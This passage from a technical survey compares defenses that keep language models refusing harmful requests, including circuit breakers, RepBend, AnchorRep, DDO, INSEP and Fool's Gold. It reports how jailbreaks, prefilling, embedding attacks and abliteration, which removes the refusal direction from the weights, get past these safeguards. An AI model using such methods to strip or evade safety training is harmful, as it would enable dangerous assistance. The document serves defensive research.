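The first term pushes the representation of every token in the hazardous text toward the same point, c·u, and the second keeps the representations of ordinary text close to their original values. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes u as a unit vector with random, non-negative entries and c as a constant chosen in advance.

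Zou and colleagues tried this loss for stopping harmful answers. It needed a lot of tuning, and training failed to converge on Llama-3-8B. On Mistral-7B, it gave a lower average attack success rate than their final loss (2.8% vs. 7.0%), but also a lower MT-Bench score (7.1 vs. 7.5). They concluded that the harmful activations don't need a random target and only have to point in a direction unlike their original one.

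### The training data

Representation rerouting (RR), the main form of circuit breakers, trains the model on two sets of text. The circuit breaker set contains text that should trigger the defense. To build it, Zou and colleagues had an uncensored language model write short harmful requests and matching answers in many categories, and discarded anything too similar to HarmBench's standard behaviors. The retain set contains text that the model should keep handling as before: ordinary conversations, XSTest prompts and, for Llama-3, examples of refusals.

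Llama-3's existing refusal training makes the first set harder to build. A harmful request normally leads the model to refuse, so the activations that follow may have little in common with those of a successful jailbreak, and rerouting them could damage the model's refusals. The researchers therefore deleted the harmful requests and kept only the harmful answers, which the model processes as if it had already begun to comply. Adding text that bypasses refusal in this way lowered the average success rate of six attacks from 5.8% to 2.5%. Leaving refusals out of the retain set reduced the success rate to 0.6%, but also made the model less capable.

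### The loss

RR runs the same text through the model in training and a frozen copy of the original, and compares their activations. For text x_s from the circuit breaker set and x_r from the retain set, the two losses are

$$L_s = \max\big(0,\ \cos(h_\theta(x_s), h_0(x_s))\big), \qquad L_r = \lVert h_\theta(x_r) - h_0(x_r)\rVert_2$$

Suppose the original model's activation for a token of a harmful answer is (3, 4). Before training, the model being trained produces the same activation, so the cosine similarity is 1. If training changes its activation to (4, 3), the similarity is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, and the loss is only slightly lower. At (−4, 3), the two activations are perpendicular and the loss is 0. Turning the activation further, to (−3, −4), would give a similarity of −1 but would not reduce the loss further, because the loss cannot go below 0.

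The second loss, applied to retained text, measures the Euclidean distance between the original and new activations. If an activation changes from (3, 4) to (4, 3), the loss is about 1.41. The loss is zero only when an activation keeps both its direction and its length. The cosine loss ignores length, and Zou and colleagues observed that rerouted activations often became much longer.

The weights of the two losses change over the T training steps:

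$$L = \alpha\Big(1 - \frac{t}{2T}\Big) L_s + \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\, L_r$$

With α = 10, the value for Llama-3, the rerouting weight falls from 10 to 7.5 halfway through training and to 5 at the end, while the retention weight rises from 0 to 2.5 and then to 5. Early training therefore mainly disrupts the harmful activations, and later training gives more weight to preserving ordinary behavior.

Zou and colleagues applied the losses at layers 10 and 20. They kept the original weights fixed and trained small matrices to add to them, a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). RR involves no search for attacks, so 150 steps took 20 minutes on one A100 GPU, while R2D2 took 16 hours on eight. The finished model needs no extra computation when it runs.

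### Results against attacks

The table shows the researchers' own results, scored by HarmBench's classifier with manual checks. Attack rows give success rates in percent. R2D2 is the model that Mazeika and colleagues trained against GCG. TAP-T reuses prompts that TAP produced for another model, and the embedding attack optimizes input embeddings instead of text.

| Test | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B with RR | Mistral-7B | R2D2 | Mistral-7B with RR |
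|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 12.4 | 1.2 | 57.8 | 16.5 | 4.9 |
| PAIR | 18.7 | 7.5 | 69.5 | 59.9 | 23.3 |
| TAP-T | 17.4 | 2.1 | 85.8 | 68.7 | 17.5 |
| GCG | 44.5 | 2.5 | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 |
| Prefilling | 84.9 | 3.3 | 95.0 | 46.9 | 4.9 |
| Embedding attack | 80.4 | 9.6 | 92.1 | 46.3 | 15.7 |
| Activation steering | 91.2 | 8.7 | 73.7 | 30.7 | 6.2 |
| Average of ten conditions | 38.1 | 3.8 | 76.7 | 31.7 | 9.8 |
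| MT-Bench | 8.05 | 8.00 | 7.60 | 6.00 | 7.53 |
| GSM8K | 78.6 | 78.5 | 42.9 | 38.1 | 44.1 |

The averages cover ten conditions, of which three are not shown and one is the test without an attack. Much of the improvement on Llama-3 comes from prefilling, the embedding attack and steering, which all require more than a prompt; on the other seven conditions, the average success rate fell from 17.8% to 2.4%. R2D2 still did better against GCG, the attack it was trained on, but much worse against most of the others. PAIR was the most successful attack on Mistral-7B with RR, as it had been on several models with other defenses.

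RR greatly improved robustness with little effect on ability. GSM8K scores barely changed, whereas LAT had lowered Llama-3-8B's score by about 30 points in Le and colleagues' tests.

The steering result is the best evidence that RR works as intended. This attack shifts the activations along a direction computed from pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, much as Arditi and colleagues did. It made the original Llama-3 comply with 91.2% of harmful requests but the RR model with 8.7%, so the defense still worked when the attack acted directly on refusal. Permanently editing the weights is a separate test. Independent attackers later broke these models at much higher rates than the rates in the table. The prefilling test was fairly mild because it used generic openings that agreed to the request, and the researchers note that an opening with harmful content can work better.

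The argument for circuit breakers depends on harmful internal states being few and similar. To examine this, Zou and colleagues split the circuit breaker set into six categories of harm, trained a separate model on each, and tested each model on all six. On Llama-3, protection was strongest in the category a model had trained on. Training on a broad category, such as harmful and illegal activities, generalized better to the others than training on a narrow one, such as cybercrime. The choice of category mattered less on Mistral-7B. Different harms therefore seem to share only part of their internal representation, so the training data still has to cover the different kinds of harm, even though the developer doesn't have to anticipate every attack.

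### Cygnet, images and agents

Zou and colleagues also built Cygnet, a version of Llama-3-8B that combines circuit breakers with other methods for controlling representations. The average success rate of attacks against it was 0.8%, and only the embedding attack succeeded at all, on 7.9% of requests. Cygnet also scored higher than the original model on MT-Bench (8.21, compared with 8.05) and GSM8K (81.0, compared with 78.6). These are the best figures in the paper, but they can't be credited to rerouting alone.

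The researchers also applied RR to the language model inside LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, which accepts pictures along with text. They trained it on harmful requests about images, then attacked it with 133 pairs of a harmful request and a picture. The attack used gradients to alter each pixel by at most about an eighth of its range to make the model comply. RR cut the attack's success rate from 91.0% to 14.3%, as scored by hand. Without an attack, a prompt telling the undefended model to refuse unsafe questions cut compliance from 77.4% to 12.0%, but with the altered images, the prompted model complied 96.2% of the time. The RR model's scores on two tests of image understanding stayed within about half a point of the original model's.

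The agent test used 100 requests for harmful actions, such as emailing someone a fake lottery win, together with software functions that could carry them out. Zou and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on other harmful function calls and had GPT-4 Turbo judge the results. Compliance fell from 58% to 8%. When they forced the response to begin with a function name, which resembles prefilling, compliance fell from 82% to 14%. The model's score on a test of ordinary function calls rose from 74.8 to 76.0. Each request led to a single response, so the experiment doesn't cover agents that reach a harmful result through a long series of harmless-looking steps.

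### Incoherent output

The rerouting loss pushes a harmful activation away from its original direction without specifying a new one. The later layers receive an activation roughly perpendicular to the one they would normally get, and often much longer. Ordinary training did not prepare them to continue from it, so the answer may begin to comply and then turn into repeated or meaningless tokens. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* describes a similar effect of RMU, which fills the residual stream with junk. Zou and colleagues suggest that training could instead aim harmful activations at the refusal direction or at the token that ends a response, but they did not test this.

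Circuit breakers can take effect before or after the model starts writing. When the opening of a harmful recipe was prefilled, Llama-3's activations changed direction from layer 10 onward while the model was still processing the prefilled words. On Mistral-7B, with the key word disguised, the change came only after the model had started to write. Some answers may therefore contain a little relevant text before they become incoherent.

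Incoherent answers are difficult to score. A rule that looks for refusal phrases may count gibberish as a successful attack because it contains none. In *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) found that HarmBench's classifier probably has a similar problem, because it tends to judge an answer by its first tokens even if the rest is nonsense. They ran an embedding attack on the Llama-3 model with circuit breakers, using six different settings and keeping the most harmful answer to each request. The success rate was 90.2% with HarmBench's classifier and 29.3% with StrongREJECT's. The lower figure is closer to the share of answers an attacker could use, but still much higher than the 9.6% reported in the original circuit breakers paper.

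On harmless requests, counting only refusals makes the defense look better than it is, because the count misses garbled answers. Zou and colleagues therefore also checked perplexity, which is high for gibberish. On 500 ordinary requests from real users, the combined rate of refusals and broken answers rose with circuit breakers from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama-3 and from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral-7B. The rate for R2D2 was 10.6%.

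Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, tested the published Llama-3 model with circuit breakers on harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks. It answered 52.4% of them, while the original model answered 92.0%. The two models did about equally well on XSTest, but the retain set included XSTest prompts.

Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorRep*, counted garbled answers separately from refusals, using 1,320 harmless OR-Bench prompts that sound dangerous. After they retrained Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers, 77.1% of its answers were gibberish. Its refusal rate fell from 66.0% to 17.4%, so counting only refusals would have made the model look much improved. The problem barely showed in its MT-Bench score, which fell from 6.42 to 6.24, probably because MT-Bench questions rarely sound dangerous. The published model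 may garble fewer answers, because its loss was applied at layers 10 and 20 rather than 18 to 30.

### RepBend

Yousefpour and colleagues' method, RepBend, replaces the cosine loss with a distance. Let v_s be the change in the model's activations on safe text since training began, v_u the change on unsafe text, and A_u the set of current activations for unsafe prompts. The loss is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert v_s\rVert_2 - \alpha\lVert v_u\rVert_2 - \beta\,\text{cos\_sim}(A_u) + \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}$$

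The first two terms keep safe activations in place and push unsafe ones away. The third rewards similar activations across unsafe prompts, which should lead to consistent refusals instead of random text. The KL term preserves the model's predictions on safe prompts.

Across eight attacks and sets of harmful prompts, the average attack success rate against RepBend's models was 3.3% for Mistral-7B and 3.1% for Llama-3-8B, compared with 11.7% and 8.0% for the published circuit breaker models. RepBend's models still produced gibberish in some cases, and Yousefpour and colleagues warn that the method can be sensitive to the weights of its loss terms.

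The second term has no lower bound, unlike the cosine loss, which explains some of this sensitivity. In the example above, an activation that has turned from (3, 4) to (−4, 3) would no longer contribute to the rerouting loss. The distance term would keep decreasing as the activation moved farther away, to (−40, 30) and beyond. Simko and colleagues point out that training therefore has to stop at the right moment.

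They also found more damage than Yousefpour and colleagues had reported. In their tests, the published RepBend version of Llama-3-8B scored 49.1% on GSM8K, down from 75.4%. Yousefpour and colleagues had reported a drop of only 1.2 points in the average over eight ability tests, including GSM8K. The GSM8K drop alone would lower that average by 3.3 points, so the two groups probably ran the tests differently, unless other scores rose to compensate.

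### Triplet training

Simko and colleagues noticed that the circuit breaker loss resembles an early form of contrastive learning, in which a model learns to place similar items close together and dissimilar ones far apart. They replaced it with a triplet loss, a later form that compares two distances:

$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \max\big(0,\ d(h_\theta, p) - d(h_\theta, h_0) + m\big)$$

Here p is the average of the new harmful activations in the batch and m is a margin. The loss reaches zero once an activation is at least m closer to p than to its original position. With a margin of 5, an activation 2 units from p and 6 from its original position has a loss of 1. If the second distance grows to 7, the loss reaches its minimum of 0, whereas RepBend's loss can keep falling indefinitely. A corresponding loss keeps harmless activations near their old positions and away from p, and a KL term limits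 changes to the model's predictions.

A second version adds adversarial training. A small network inserted at a random layer learns to make the model produce harmful answers, and the triplet loss uses the resulting activations. This method resembles LAT. It addresses the problem that a plain request doesn't produce the activations of a successful jailbreak, which is also why Zou and colleagues deleted the harmful requests.

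The table gives attack success rates on Llama-3-8B in percent, with the HarmBench score first and the StrongREJECT score second. REINFORCE-GCG is a version of GCG that optimizes for the harmfulness of the model's own answers instead of for a fixed opening. The embedding column uses the best of six attack settings for each request.

| Defense | GCG | REINFORCE-GCG | Embedding attack |
|---|---|---|---|
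| None | 31.3 / 18.8 | 52.5 / 40.0 | 100.0 / 90.2 |
| Circuit breakers | 2.9 / 1.4 | 13.8 / 3.8 | 90.2 / 29.3 |
| RepBend | 2.9 / 0.0 | 11.3 / 6.3 | 73.2 / 39.0 |
| Triplet | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 65.9 / 12.2 |
| Triplet with adversarial training | 0.0 / 0.0 | 3.8 / 2.5 | 75.6 / 4.9 |

Both versions improve on circuit breakers, and GSM8K scores fell by about a point at most. The figures in the paper's introduction make the improvement look more consistent than it is, because they come from different versions and different graders. The drop from 29% to 5% for embedding attacks was measured on the adversarial version with StrongREJECT, and the drop from 14% to 0% for REINFORCE-GCG was measured on the plain version with HarmBench's classifier. The tests were also small, with 41 requests for the embedding attack and 80 for REINFORCE-GCG.

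### Jailbreak path unlearning

*JPU* (Wang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) returned to training on attacks. Its method, jailbreak path unlearning, keeps a pool of jailbreak prompts, selects those that the current model doesn't reliably refuse, and creates variations of them. It then estimates how much each connection in the middle and later layers contributes to the token "Sure", subtracts the connection's contribution on harmless text, and selects the top 5%. The loss for these connections rewards refusals and pulls harmful activations toward the average of a set of safe ones, whereas RR gives harmful activations no target.

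On a mixture of jailbreaks from six methods, JPU reduced the attack success rate on Llama-2-7B from 21.2% to 4.4%, while circuit breakers reduced it to 11.2%. On Llama-3-8B, JPU reduced it only from 16.4% to 12.2%, and circuit breakers reduced it to 14.8%. JPU also lowered the share of XSTest prompts that the Llama-3 model wrongly refused, from 3.2% to 1.6%. JPU trains on jailbreak prompts and circuit breakers do not, so part of its advantage may come from training on similar attacks.

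### AnchorRep

Wertheizer and colleagues designed AnchorRep to stop suffixes made on one model from working on another. It trains a model to represent harmful prompts differently from a second, frozen model, called the anchor. Because the two models' activations can have different lengths, AnchorRep compares the relationships between prompts within each model. For each model, it centers the activations and takes the dot product for every pair of prompts. The cosine similarity of the two resulting tables is called centered kernel alignment (CKA), and training lowers it. Other terms in the loss pull harmful prompts toward a refusal direction and keep ordinary behavior unchanged.

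The researchers tested 2,000 GCG prompts made on 20 models. The success rate fell from 36% to 1.1% on Mistral-7B and was at most about 1% on each of the four other defended models. The defense helped Llama-3-8B little, because suffixes from any one source model had worked on the undefended version at most 5% of the time. Attacks aimed at the defended models succeeded more often. TAP succeeded 42% of the time on Llama-3-8B, compared with 50% before the defense, and an embedding attack succeeded 40% to 88% of the time on the two 14-billion-parameter models.

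The paper calls the push away from the anchor its core security mechanism, but its own results cast doubt on this. When the researchers removed that term on Mistral-7B, the transferred suffixes still failed every time, but over-refusal rose by 32.4 points instead of 4.1. The refusal terms alone were therefore enough to stop these attacks, and the push away from the anchor seems mainly to have limited over-refusal. The motivation is also uncertain, because suffixes transferred better between models with more similar representations only within the same family, where the rank correlation was 0.91. Between families, the correlation was −0.34.

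AnchorRep's clearest advantage is that its output is more coherent. The table gives the percentage of answers to the harmless OR-Bench prompts that were garbled. Wertheizer and colleagues ran the training for every method.

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 77.1 | 22.1 |
| RMU | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| RepBend | 0.1 | 10.0 |
| Triplet | 28.4 | 33.6 |
| AnchorRep | 0.0 | 0.0 |

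RMU's figures are low, but it gave Mistral-7B little protection, as transferred suffixes still succeeded 33.9% of the time. The triplet model's MMLU score fell by 32.3 points on Mistral-7B, although Simko and colleagues had found almost no loss on Llama-3-8B. These methods are sensitive to their settings, and a group that retrains competing methods may not find the best settings for them.

AnchorRep's models often responded to harmful requests with fluent answers that contained nothing usable, such as a description of an invented device. Automatic judges sometimes counted these as successful attacks, so the researchers checked every flagged answer by hand.

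## Tests of whether open-weight models can resist removal of the direction

Most of the attacks used to test circuit breakers and their successors did not change the model's weights. A developer who releases the weights also has to expect people to edit them. The developer can act only once, before release, and the attacker then has unlimited time. In the threat model of Brugere and colleagues, the attacker uses their own prompts to compute a refusal direction from the defended model. They can try different layers, edit strengths and numbers of directions, and keep whichever edit works best.

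Such edits are common. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) cites an audit that found more than 8,600 safety-modified models in public repositories, with tens of millions of combined downloads.

### Longer refusals

In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) suspected that abliteration works so well because refusals are short and formulaic, which concentrates the refusal signal. They trained models to give extended refusals, with a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and a short ethical explanation. The training data contained 4,289 harmful prompts with refusals of this kind written by GPT-4o, and 5,711 ordinary instructions with helpful answers.

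They then computed new directions from each trained model and used the one that reduced refusal most, provided that at least 70% of the edited model's answers remained coherent. The table gives the percentage of 550 harmful questions that each model refused.

| Model | Original | Original, edited | Extended refusal | Extended refusal, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 100.0 | 20.7 | 100.0 | 92.7 |
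| Qwen2.5-3B | 93.1 | 15.1 | 100.0 | 90.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 93.8 | 13.6 | 100.0 | 96.7 |

Removing the direction lowered the refusal rate by nearly 80 points in the original models, but by at most 9.1 points in the trained ones. The edit also did more damage to the trained models' general performance. In the trained Llama-2, the share of coherent answers fell from 100% to 89.1%, and the MMLU score fell from 46.4 to 41.8.

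The refusal figures may be somewhat too high because the judge only classified answers as safe or unsafe, so a harmless overview with no refusal after it would count as a success for the defense. The study also has no comparison model trained on the same prompts with short refusals, so some of the benefit may come from the extra safety training rather than the length of the refusals.

Abu Shairah and colleagues attribute the result to the distance between the average harmful and harmless representations, which abliteration reduced less in the trained models. This can't be the whole explanation, because after abliteration the distance was smaller in the trained Llama-2 (61.0) than in the original (83.3), yet the trained model still refused far more often. Timing may matter too. The attack measures activations before the model's first word, and a model that opens with an overview doesn't have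 to commit to refusing by then.

### Training against simulated edits

Abliteration-resistant tuning (ART) simulates abliteration's weight edit during training, whereas ReFAT and DeepRefusal intervene on activations. Kuo, Smith and Yadav developed ART in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) after finding that defenses against harmful fine-tuning did not stop abliteration. One of these defenses, SEAM, trains a model so that fine-tuning it on harmful data also damages its general ability. On Llama-3.1-8B with SEAM, abliteration raised the attack success rate on HarmBench from 1% to 93%.

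That figure is for an attacker who keeps trying. Kuo and colleagues tried up to 96 edits and counted a request as broken if any of them worked. When they used other prompts to choose a single edit in advance, it succeeded on 84% of AdvBench requests but only 8% of HarmBench requests. With ten edits chosen the same way, success on HarmBench reached 93% again.

At each training step, ART computes a direction for every layer and finds the layer where removing it makes harmful answers most likely. It applies that edit to a copy of the model and measures the copy's average loss ℓ on harmful answers. Training then lowers

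$$L = -\log(\ell + \varepsilon)$$

where ε is a small constant. L falls as harmful answers become less likely. When ℓ rises from 1 to 4, L falls by about 1.39, but a further rise from 4 to 7 lowers it by only 0.56, so the model gains less and less from making harmful answers even more improbable. A second loss preserves the unedited model's behavior. Unlike ReFAT, ART doesn't specify what the edited model should write instead of a harmful answer.

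ART reduced abliteration's success rate from 93% to 49% on Gemma-3-1B and from 99% to 65% on Llama-3.1-8B. Most requests to the Llama model still got a harmful answer from at least one edited version of it. When the attacker also prefilled the response with an agreeing opening, ART reduced the rate on Gemma from 96% to 67%. With ART, the Gemma model also refused 11% of ordinary instructions, up from none.

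### Misleading the attacker's estimate

Another approach leaves refusal in place and makes its direction harder to find. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, edits the matrices that write to the residual stream so that they write a random vector, or alias, in place of the refusal signal. With a single direction r̂ and alias a, a matrix that used to write the output o now writes

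$$o' = o + (a - \hat r)\,(\hat r^{\top} o)$$

For example, let r̂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0), o = (3, 4, 2) and a = (0, 0, 0.2). The component of o along r̂ is 5, so the edit subtracts 5r̂ = (3, 4, 0) and adds 5a = (0, 0, 1), which leaves (0, 0, 3). Truong's method, AMRA, then adjusts the matrices that read from the residual stream so that they produce much the same output from the new signal as from the old one. AMRA can protect only a model whose original weights were never public, because otherwise an attacker would edit the originals.

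AMRA was tested only against directional ablation. The attack lowered the undefended Llama-3-8B's refusal score from 10.03 to 5.69, where higher means more refusal. With AMRA, the score after the attack was 7.85. Truong's version of the attack was probably weak, because it left the undefended model with more than half of its score, whereas Arditi and colleagues had almost eliminated this model's refusals by ablation. On Gemma-2-9B, AMRA raised the score after the attack from −16.0 to −1.3, but accuracy on GSM8K math problems fell from 56.2% to 33.6%.

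Decoy direction optimization (DDO) adds a false signal instead of hiding the real one. Muhamed and colleagues take over a few MLP neurons that contribute little to the model's output. Each neuron reads the component a along the refusal direction and writes a vector along a perpendicular decoy direction u:

$$\text{decoy}(a) = s\,\beta a^2\,\sigma(\beta a)\,u$$

The constants s and β control the decoy's strength, and σ rises from 0 to 1 as its input grows. With both constants set to 1, a harmful prompt with a = 5 produces a decoy of about 24.8, and a harmless one with a = 1 produces about 0.7. The two prompts differ by 4 along the refusal direction and by 24.1 along the decoy. The attacker's difference-in-means vector therefore points mostly along the decoy and has a cosine similarity of 0.16 with the refusal direction. If a later layer writes a refusal component of 5 with no decoy, ablating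 the attacker's vector leaves 4.87 of that component.

Muhamed and colleagues prove that a strong enough decoy limits the overlap between the attacker's direction and the true one. But a small overlap isn't enough by itself, because ablating the difference-in-means direction at a layer where the decoy is present still makes the average harmful and harmless activations identical, including along the refusal direction. This may be why random perpendicular decoys helped little. With them, the attack still succeeded 72.3% of the time on Llama-3-8B, compared with 85.1% on the undefended model. DDO therefore trains the decoys against a simulated attack, rewarding those that keep the model's output the same after ablation. All other weights stay fixed, and a run takes about two minutes on one A100 GPU, though the researchers try several settings for each model.

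The table gives the success rate (%) of standard ablation, averaged over four versions of the attack and three judges. The competing defenses for Llama-3-8B are published models, while Muhamed and colleagues trained the competing defenses for the other models.

| Model | No defense | Circuit breakers | RepBend | LAT | ReFAT | DDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 85.1 | 1.1 | 4.8 | 6.8 | 4.4 | 1.8 |
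| Yi-1.5-9B | 84.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.7 | 77.6 | 24.8 | 0.0 | 8.4 | 8.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 66.5 | 65.0 | 5.5 | 0.0 | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 86.3 | 35.2 | 81.0 | 4.2 | 57.6 | 0.0 |
| GLM-4-9B | 87.0 | 6.5 | 13.3 | 59.2 | 52.9 | 2.0 |

DDO is the only defense that stayed below 10% on every model. Some of the 0% results don't reflect real protection. The LAT versions of Yi and Qwen3 answered almost none of XSTest's harmless prompts. The Yi model with circuit breakers complied with 50.3% of plain harmful requests before any attack, so its 0% under ablation probably means the attack broke its output.

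A defense that resists standard ablation may still fail against stronger edits. Muhamed and colleagues ran a public tool that automatically searches for an effective weight edit, and reported the best of 200 attempts on Llama-3-8B. The attack succeeded 88.7% of the time with no defense, 85.3% with ReFAT and 82.3% with LAT, so these two defenses barely helped. The rate was 24.0% with circuit breakers, 18.0% with DDO and 1.3% with RepBend. They suggest that RepBend's training spreads refusal over many parameters, while DDO's few edits are easier to undo.

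In the adaptive test, the attacker repeatedly measured and removed what remained of the refusal signal, for up to eight rounds. The attack's highest success rate in any round was 58% against RepBend, 60% against ReFAT, 65% against DDO and 75% against circuit breakers. The edited DDO model scored 5.82 on MT-Bench after the last round, so it remained fairly usable.

The 1.8% comes from a version of DDO with one decoy per layer, and the 65% from a version with eight groups of decoys that respond differently to different prompts. Varied decoys protect better when the attacker removes many directions, but each decoy is weaker. In one comparison, going from one group to four raised the success rate of a one-direction attack from 10% to 27%. A developer who expects adaptive attackers therefore can't count on the 1.8%.

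### Making harmful and harmless prompts overlap

INSEP, the defense of Brugere and colleagues, reduces the difference that the attacker measures. Let p be an activation's component along the difference-in-means direction. For a set U of harmful prompts and a set S of harmless ones, their separability measure is

$$d = \frac{\big(\mathbb{E}_U[p] - \mathbb{E}_S[p]\big)^2}{\operatorname{Var}_U[p] + \operatorname{Var}_S[p]}$$

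If both variances are 1 and the averages are 4 apart, d is 16/2 = 8. Narrowing the gap to 1 lowers d to 0.5. Shrinking all the activations doesn't lower d. Halving them, for example, gives a gap of 2 and variances of 0.25, so d is still 4/0.5 = 8.

At each step, INSEP draws 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts and selects the 64 of each kind that are easiest to separate. Training lowers d on these prompts while other losses preserve the model's own refusals and helpful answers. Another loss trains the model to refuse even when its response has been prefilled with an opening that agrees to the request.

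Before training, the direction an attacker would compute on Llama-3.2-1B separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly, with a score of 0.997 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. After training, the score was 0.488. The model could still distinguish the prompts, since another direction separated them with a score of 0.999. But removing that direction did not break refusal either. The average StrongREJECT score was 0.036, compared with 0.395 for the corresponding attack on the original model. This second direction seems to reflect what a prompt is about without controlling whether the model refuses.

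### Comparing seven defenses

Brugere and colleagues then compared INSEP with six other defenses: RR, LAT, ReFAT, ART, AMRA and Booster, a method designed to resist harmful fine-tuning. They trained each defense three times, with its published default settings, on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They used five attacks, of which one is prefilling and the other four edit the weights. The weight edits include a plain difference-in-means edit, an edit that removes several directions and the automated search.

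A low harm score can come from a broken model. When asked for a controversial blog headline, one ART model replied that it wasn't sure what "controversial" meant. An AMRA model asked about making a replica document for a prank produced repetitive gibberish. A harm classifier counts replies like these as safe, so the researchers also had a language model judge whether answers were coherent and whether they directly addressed the request. They combined the measures in one score:

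$$(1-\text{harm}) \times \min(\text{coherence},\ \text{directness},\ 1-\text{over-refusal}) \times \min\!\Big(1, \tfrac{\text{MMLU}}{\text{MMLU}_{\text{original}}}\Big)$$

The minimum prevents a good result on one measure from making up for a bad one on another. For example, LAT had an average harm score of 0.003 on Llama-3.2-1B, the best of any defense on that model, but the defended model answered only 13.2% of harmless prompts that sound alarming and kept 66% of its original MMLU score. The combined score is 0.997 × 0.132 × 0.66, or about 0.09.

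The table shows average results over the eight models (seven for AMRA). Lower is better in the three harm columns and higher is better in the last two.

| Defense | Harm, plain edit | Harm, automated search | Harm, mean of five attacks | Combined score, mean harm | Combined score, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.080 | 0.081 | 0.083 | 0.799 | 0.741 |
| RR | 0.281 | 0.571 | 0.308 | 0.563 | 0.323 |
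| ART | 0.368 | 0.371 | 0.352 | 0.556 | 0.403 |
| LAT | 0.436 | 0.506 | 0.225 | 0.517 | 0.215 |
| Booster | 0.353 | 0.645 | 0.377 | 0.474 | 0.225 |
| None | 0.455 | 0.820 | 0.499 | 0.469 | 0.170 |
| ReFAT | 0.643 | 0.704 | 0.586 | 0.391 | 0.230 |
| AMRA | 0.126 | 0.215 | 0.162 | 0.378 | 0.326 |

INSEP has the highest combined score by a wide margin. AMRA ranks second on harm alone, but it damaged several models so badly that its combined score is lower than that of having no defense. With AMRA, only 17% of Gemma-2-2B's answers addressed the request. LAT stopped prefilling attacks almost completely, with a harm score of 0.003, but it gave little protection against the plain edit.

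Models trained with ReFAT had a higher average harm score than models with no defense. On Qwen2.5-7B, ReFAT training raised the harm score under prefilling from 0.101 to 0.528. A poor reimplementation could be part of the reason, since other researchers had also struggled to reproduce ReFAT. But Muhamed and colleagues also found that ablation succeeded against their ReFAT versions of Mistral and GLM-4 more than half the time, and that the automated search defeated their ReFAT version of Llama-3.

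Default settings put some methods at a disadvantage. With these settings, RR barely changed Qwen2.5-7B's harm score under the plain edit, which was 0.801 before training and 0.797 after. When Brugere and colleagues searched 100 settings for each of five defenses on this model, RR's best combined score rose from 0.459 to 0.763. That version still had a harm score of 0.824 under the plain edit, so its improvement came from the other attacks. INSEP's best combined score in the same search was 0.949.

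The benchmark also favors INSEP, though it is hard to measure by how much. The group that developed INSEP ran the comparison, and the attacks computed their directions from prompts that largely overlap INSEP's training data. When the directions were computed from a separate collection of prompts, INSEP's harm score on Llama-3.2-1B was only 0.033, compared with 0.489 for the original model, so the overlap probably explains little on that model. INSEP is also trained directly against prefilling, one of the attacks in the benchmark. With prefilling excluded, INSEP still led on average, but ART was slightly ahead on Mistral-7B.

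When the attacker computed directions at several template tokens, the highest harm score against INSEP on Llama-3.2-1B rose to 0.328, compared with 0.795 for the original model. Training INSEP on the last five tokens instead of only the last lowered the score to 0.133. Brugere and colleagues did not test an attacker who uses optimization to find a new direction in the defended model, as Wollschläger and colleagues did with ordinary models. They also did not test DDO, so the two newest defenses have not been tested against the same attacks.

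### Wrong answers after refusal is gone

In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich (2026) assumes that the attacker will succeed in removing refusal and tries to make the edited model unreliable. He trains the model so that, once edited, it gives fluent, confident answers in which a critical detail is wrong. As released, the model should refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones as it did before this training.

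A simpler experiment shows that training can make a behavior depend on whether a model has been abliterated. Russinovich trained Qwen3-14B to produce a harmless marker phrase in response to certain prompts while simulating abliteration. The trained model produced the phrase in 0.55% of responses before real abliteration and 99.98% after. With ordinary training, the rates were 78.31% before and 0.14% after.

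For hazardous requests in chemistry and biology, Russinovich first removes the model's refusal and trains it on prepared wrong answers. The model then generates its own answers with refusal still removed, and preference training favors those with an error that would make the procedure fail. Losses on the unedited model keep its refusals and ordinary answers close to those of the original model.

Seven of the eight models tested met the success criteria. After a new edit, 51% to 90% of their answers to unfamiliar hazardous requests had a fatal flaw. These rates were 27 to 84 percentage points higher than for edited models without the defense. The eighth model, Qwen3.5-9B, had a fatal flaw in only 20.2% of its answers.

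The usual tests give the wrong answers high scores, so an ordinary attack success rate would make this defense look like a near-total failure. On a set of StrongREJECT requests, the edited Qwen3-14B scored 0.74 for answer quality with the defense and 0.79 without it. Among answers that scored at least 0.5, however, 98% had a fatal flaw with the defense, compared with 38% without it.

An attacker can ask the same question many times and combine the answers, so that errors that vary between them may cancel out. Combining 64 answers gave a fully usable procedure for 2 of 24 test prompts on Qwen3-14B and 15 of 24 on Qwen3.5-27B. The defense therefore seems to resist repeated questioning on the first model but not the second, even though about half of the second model's individual answers had a fatal flaw.

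Like AMRA, the method works only if the original weights were never public. It also has no effect on prompts that break refusal without editing the weights. People who download an edited model without knowing about the defense may receive false information that sounds reliable. Russinovich found that 6.9% of the defended models' answers might increase the danger to someone who followed them, compared with 1.3% of naturally flawed answers from undefended models.

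### What happens under fine-tuning

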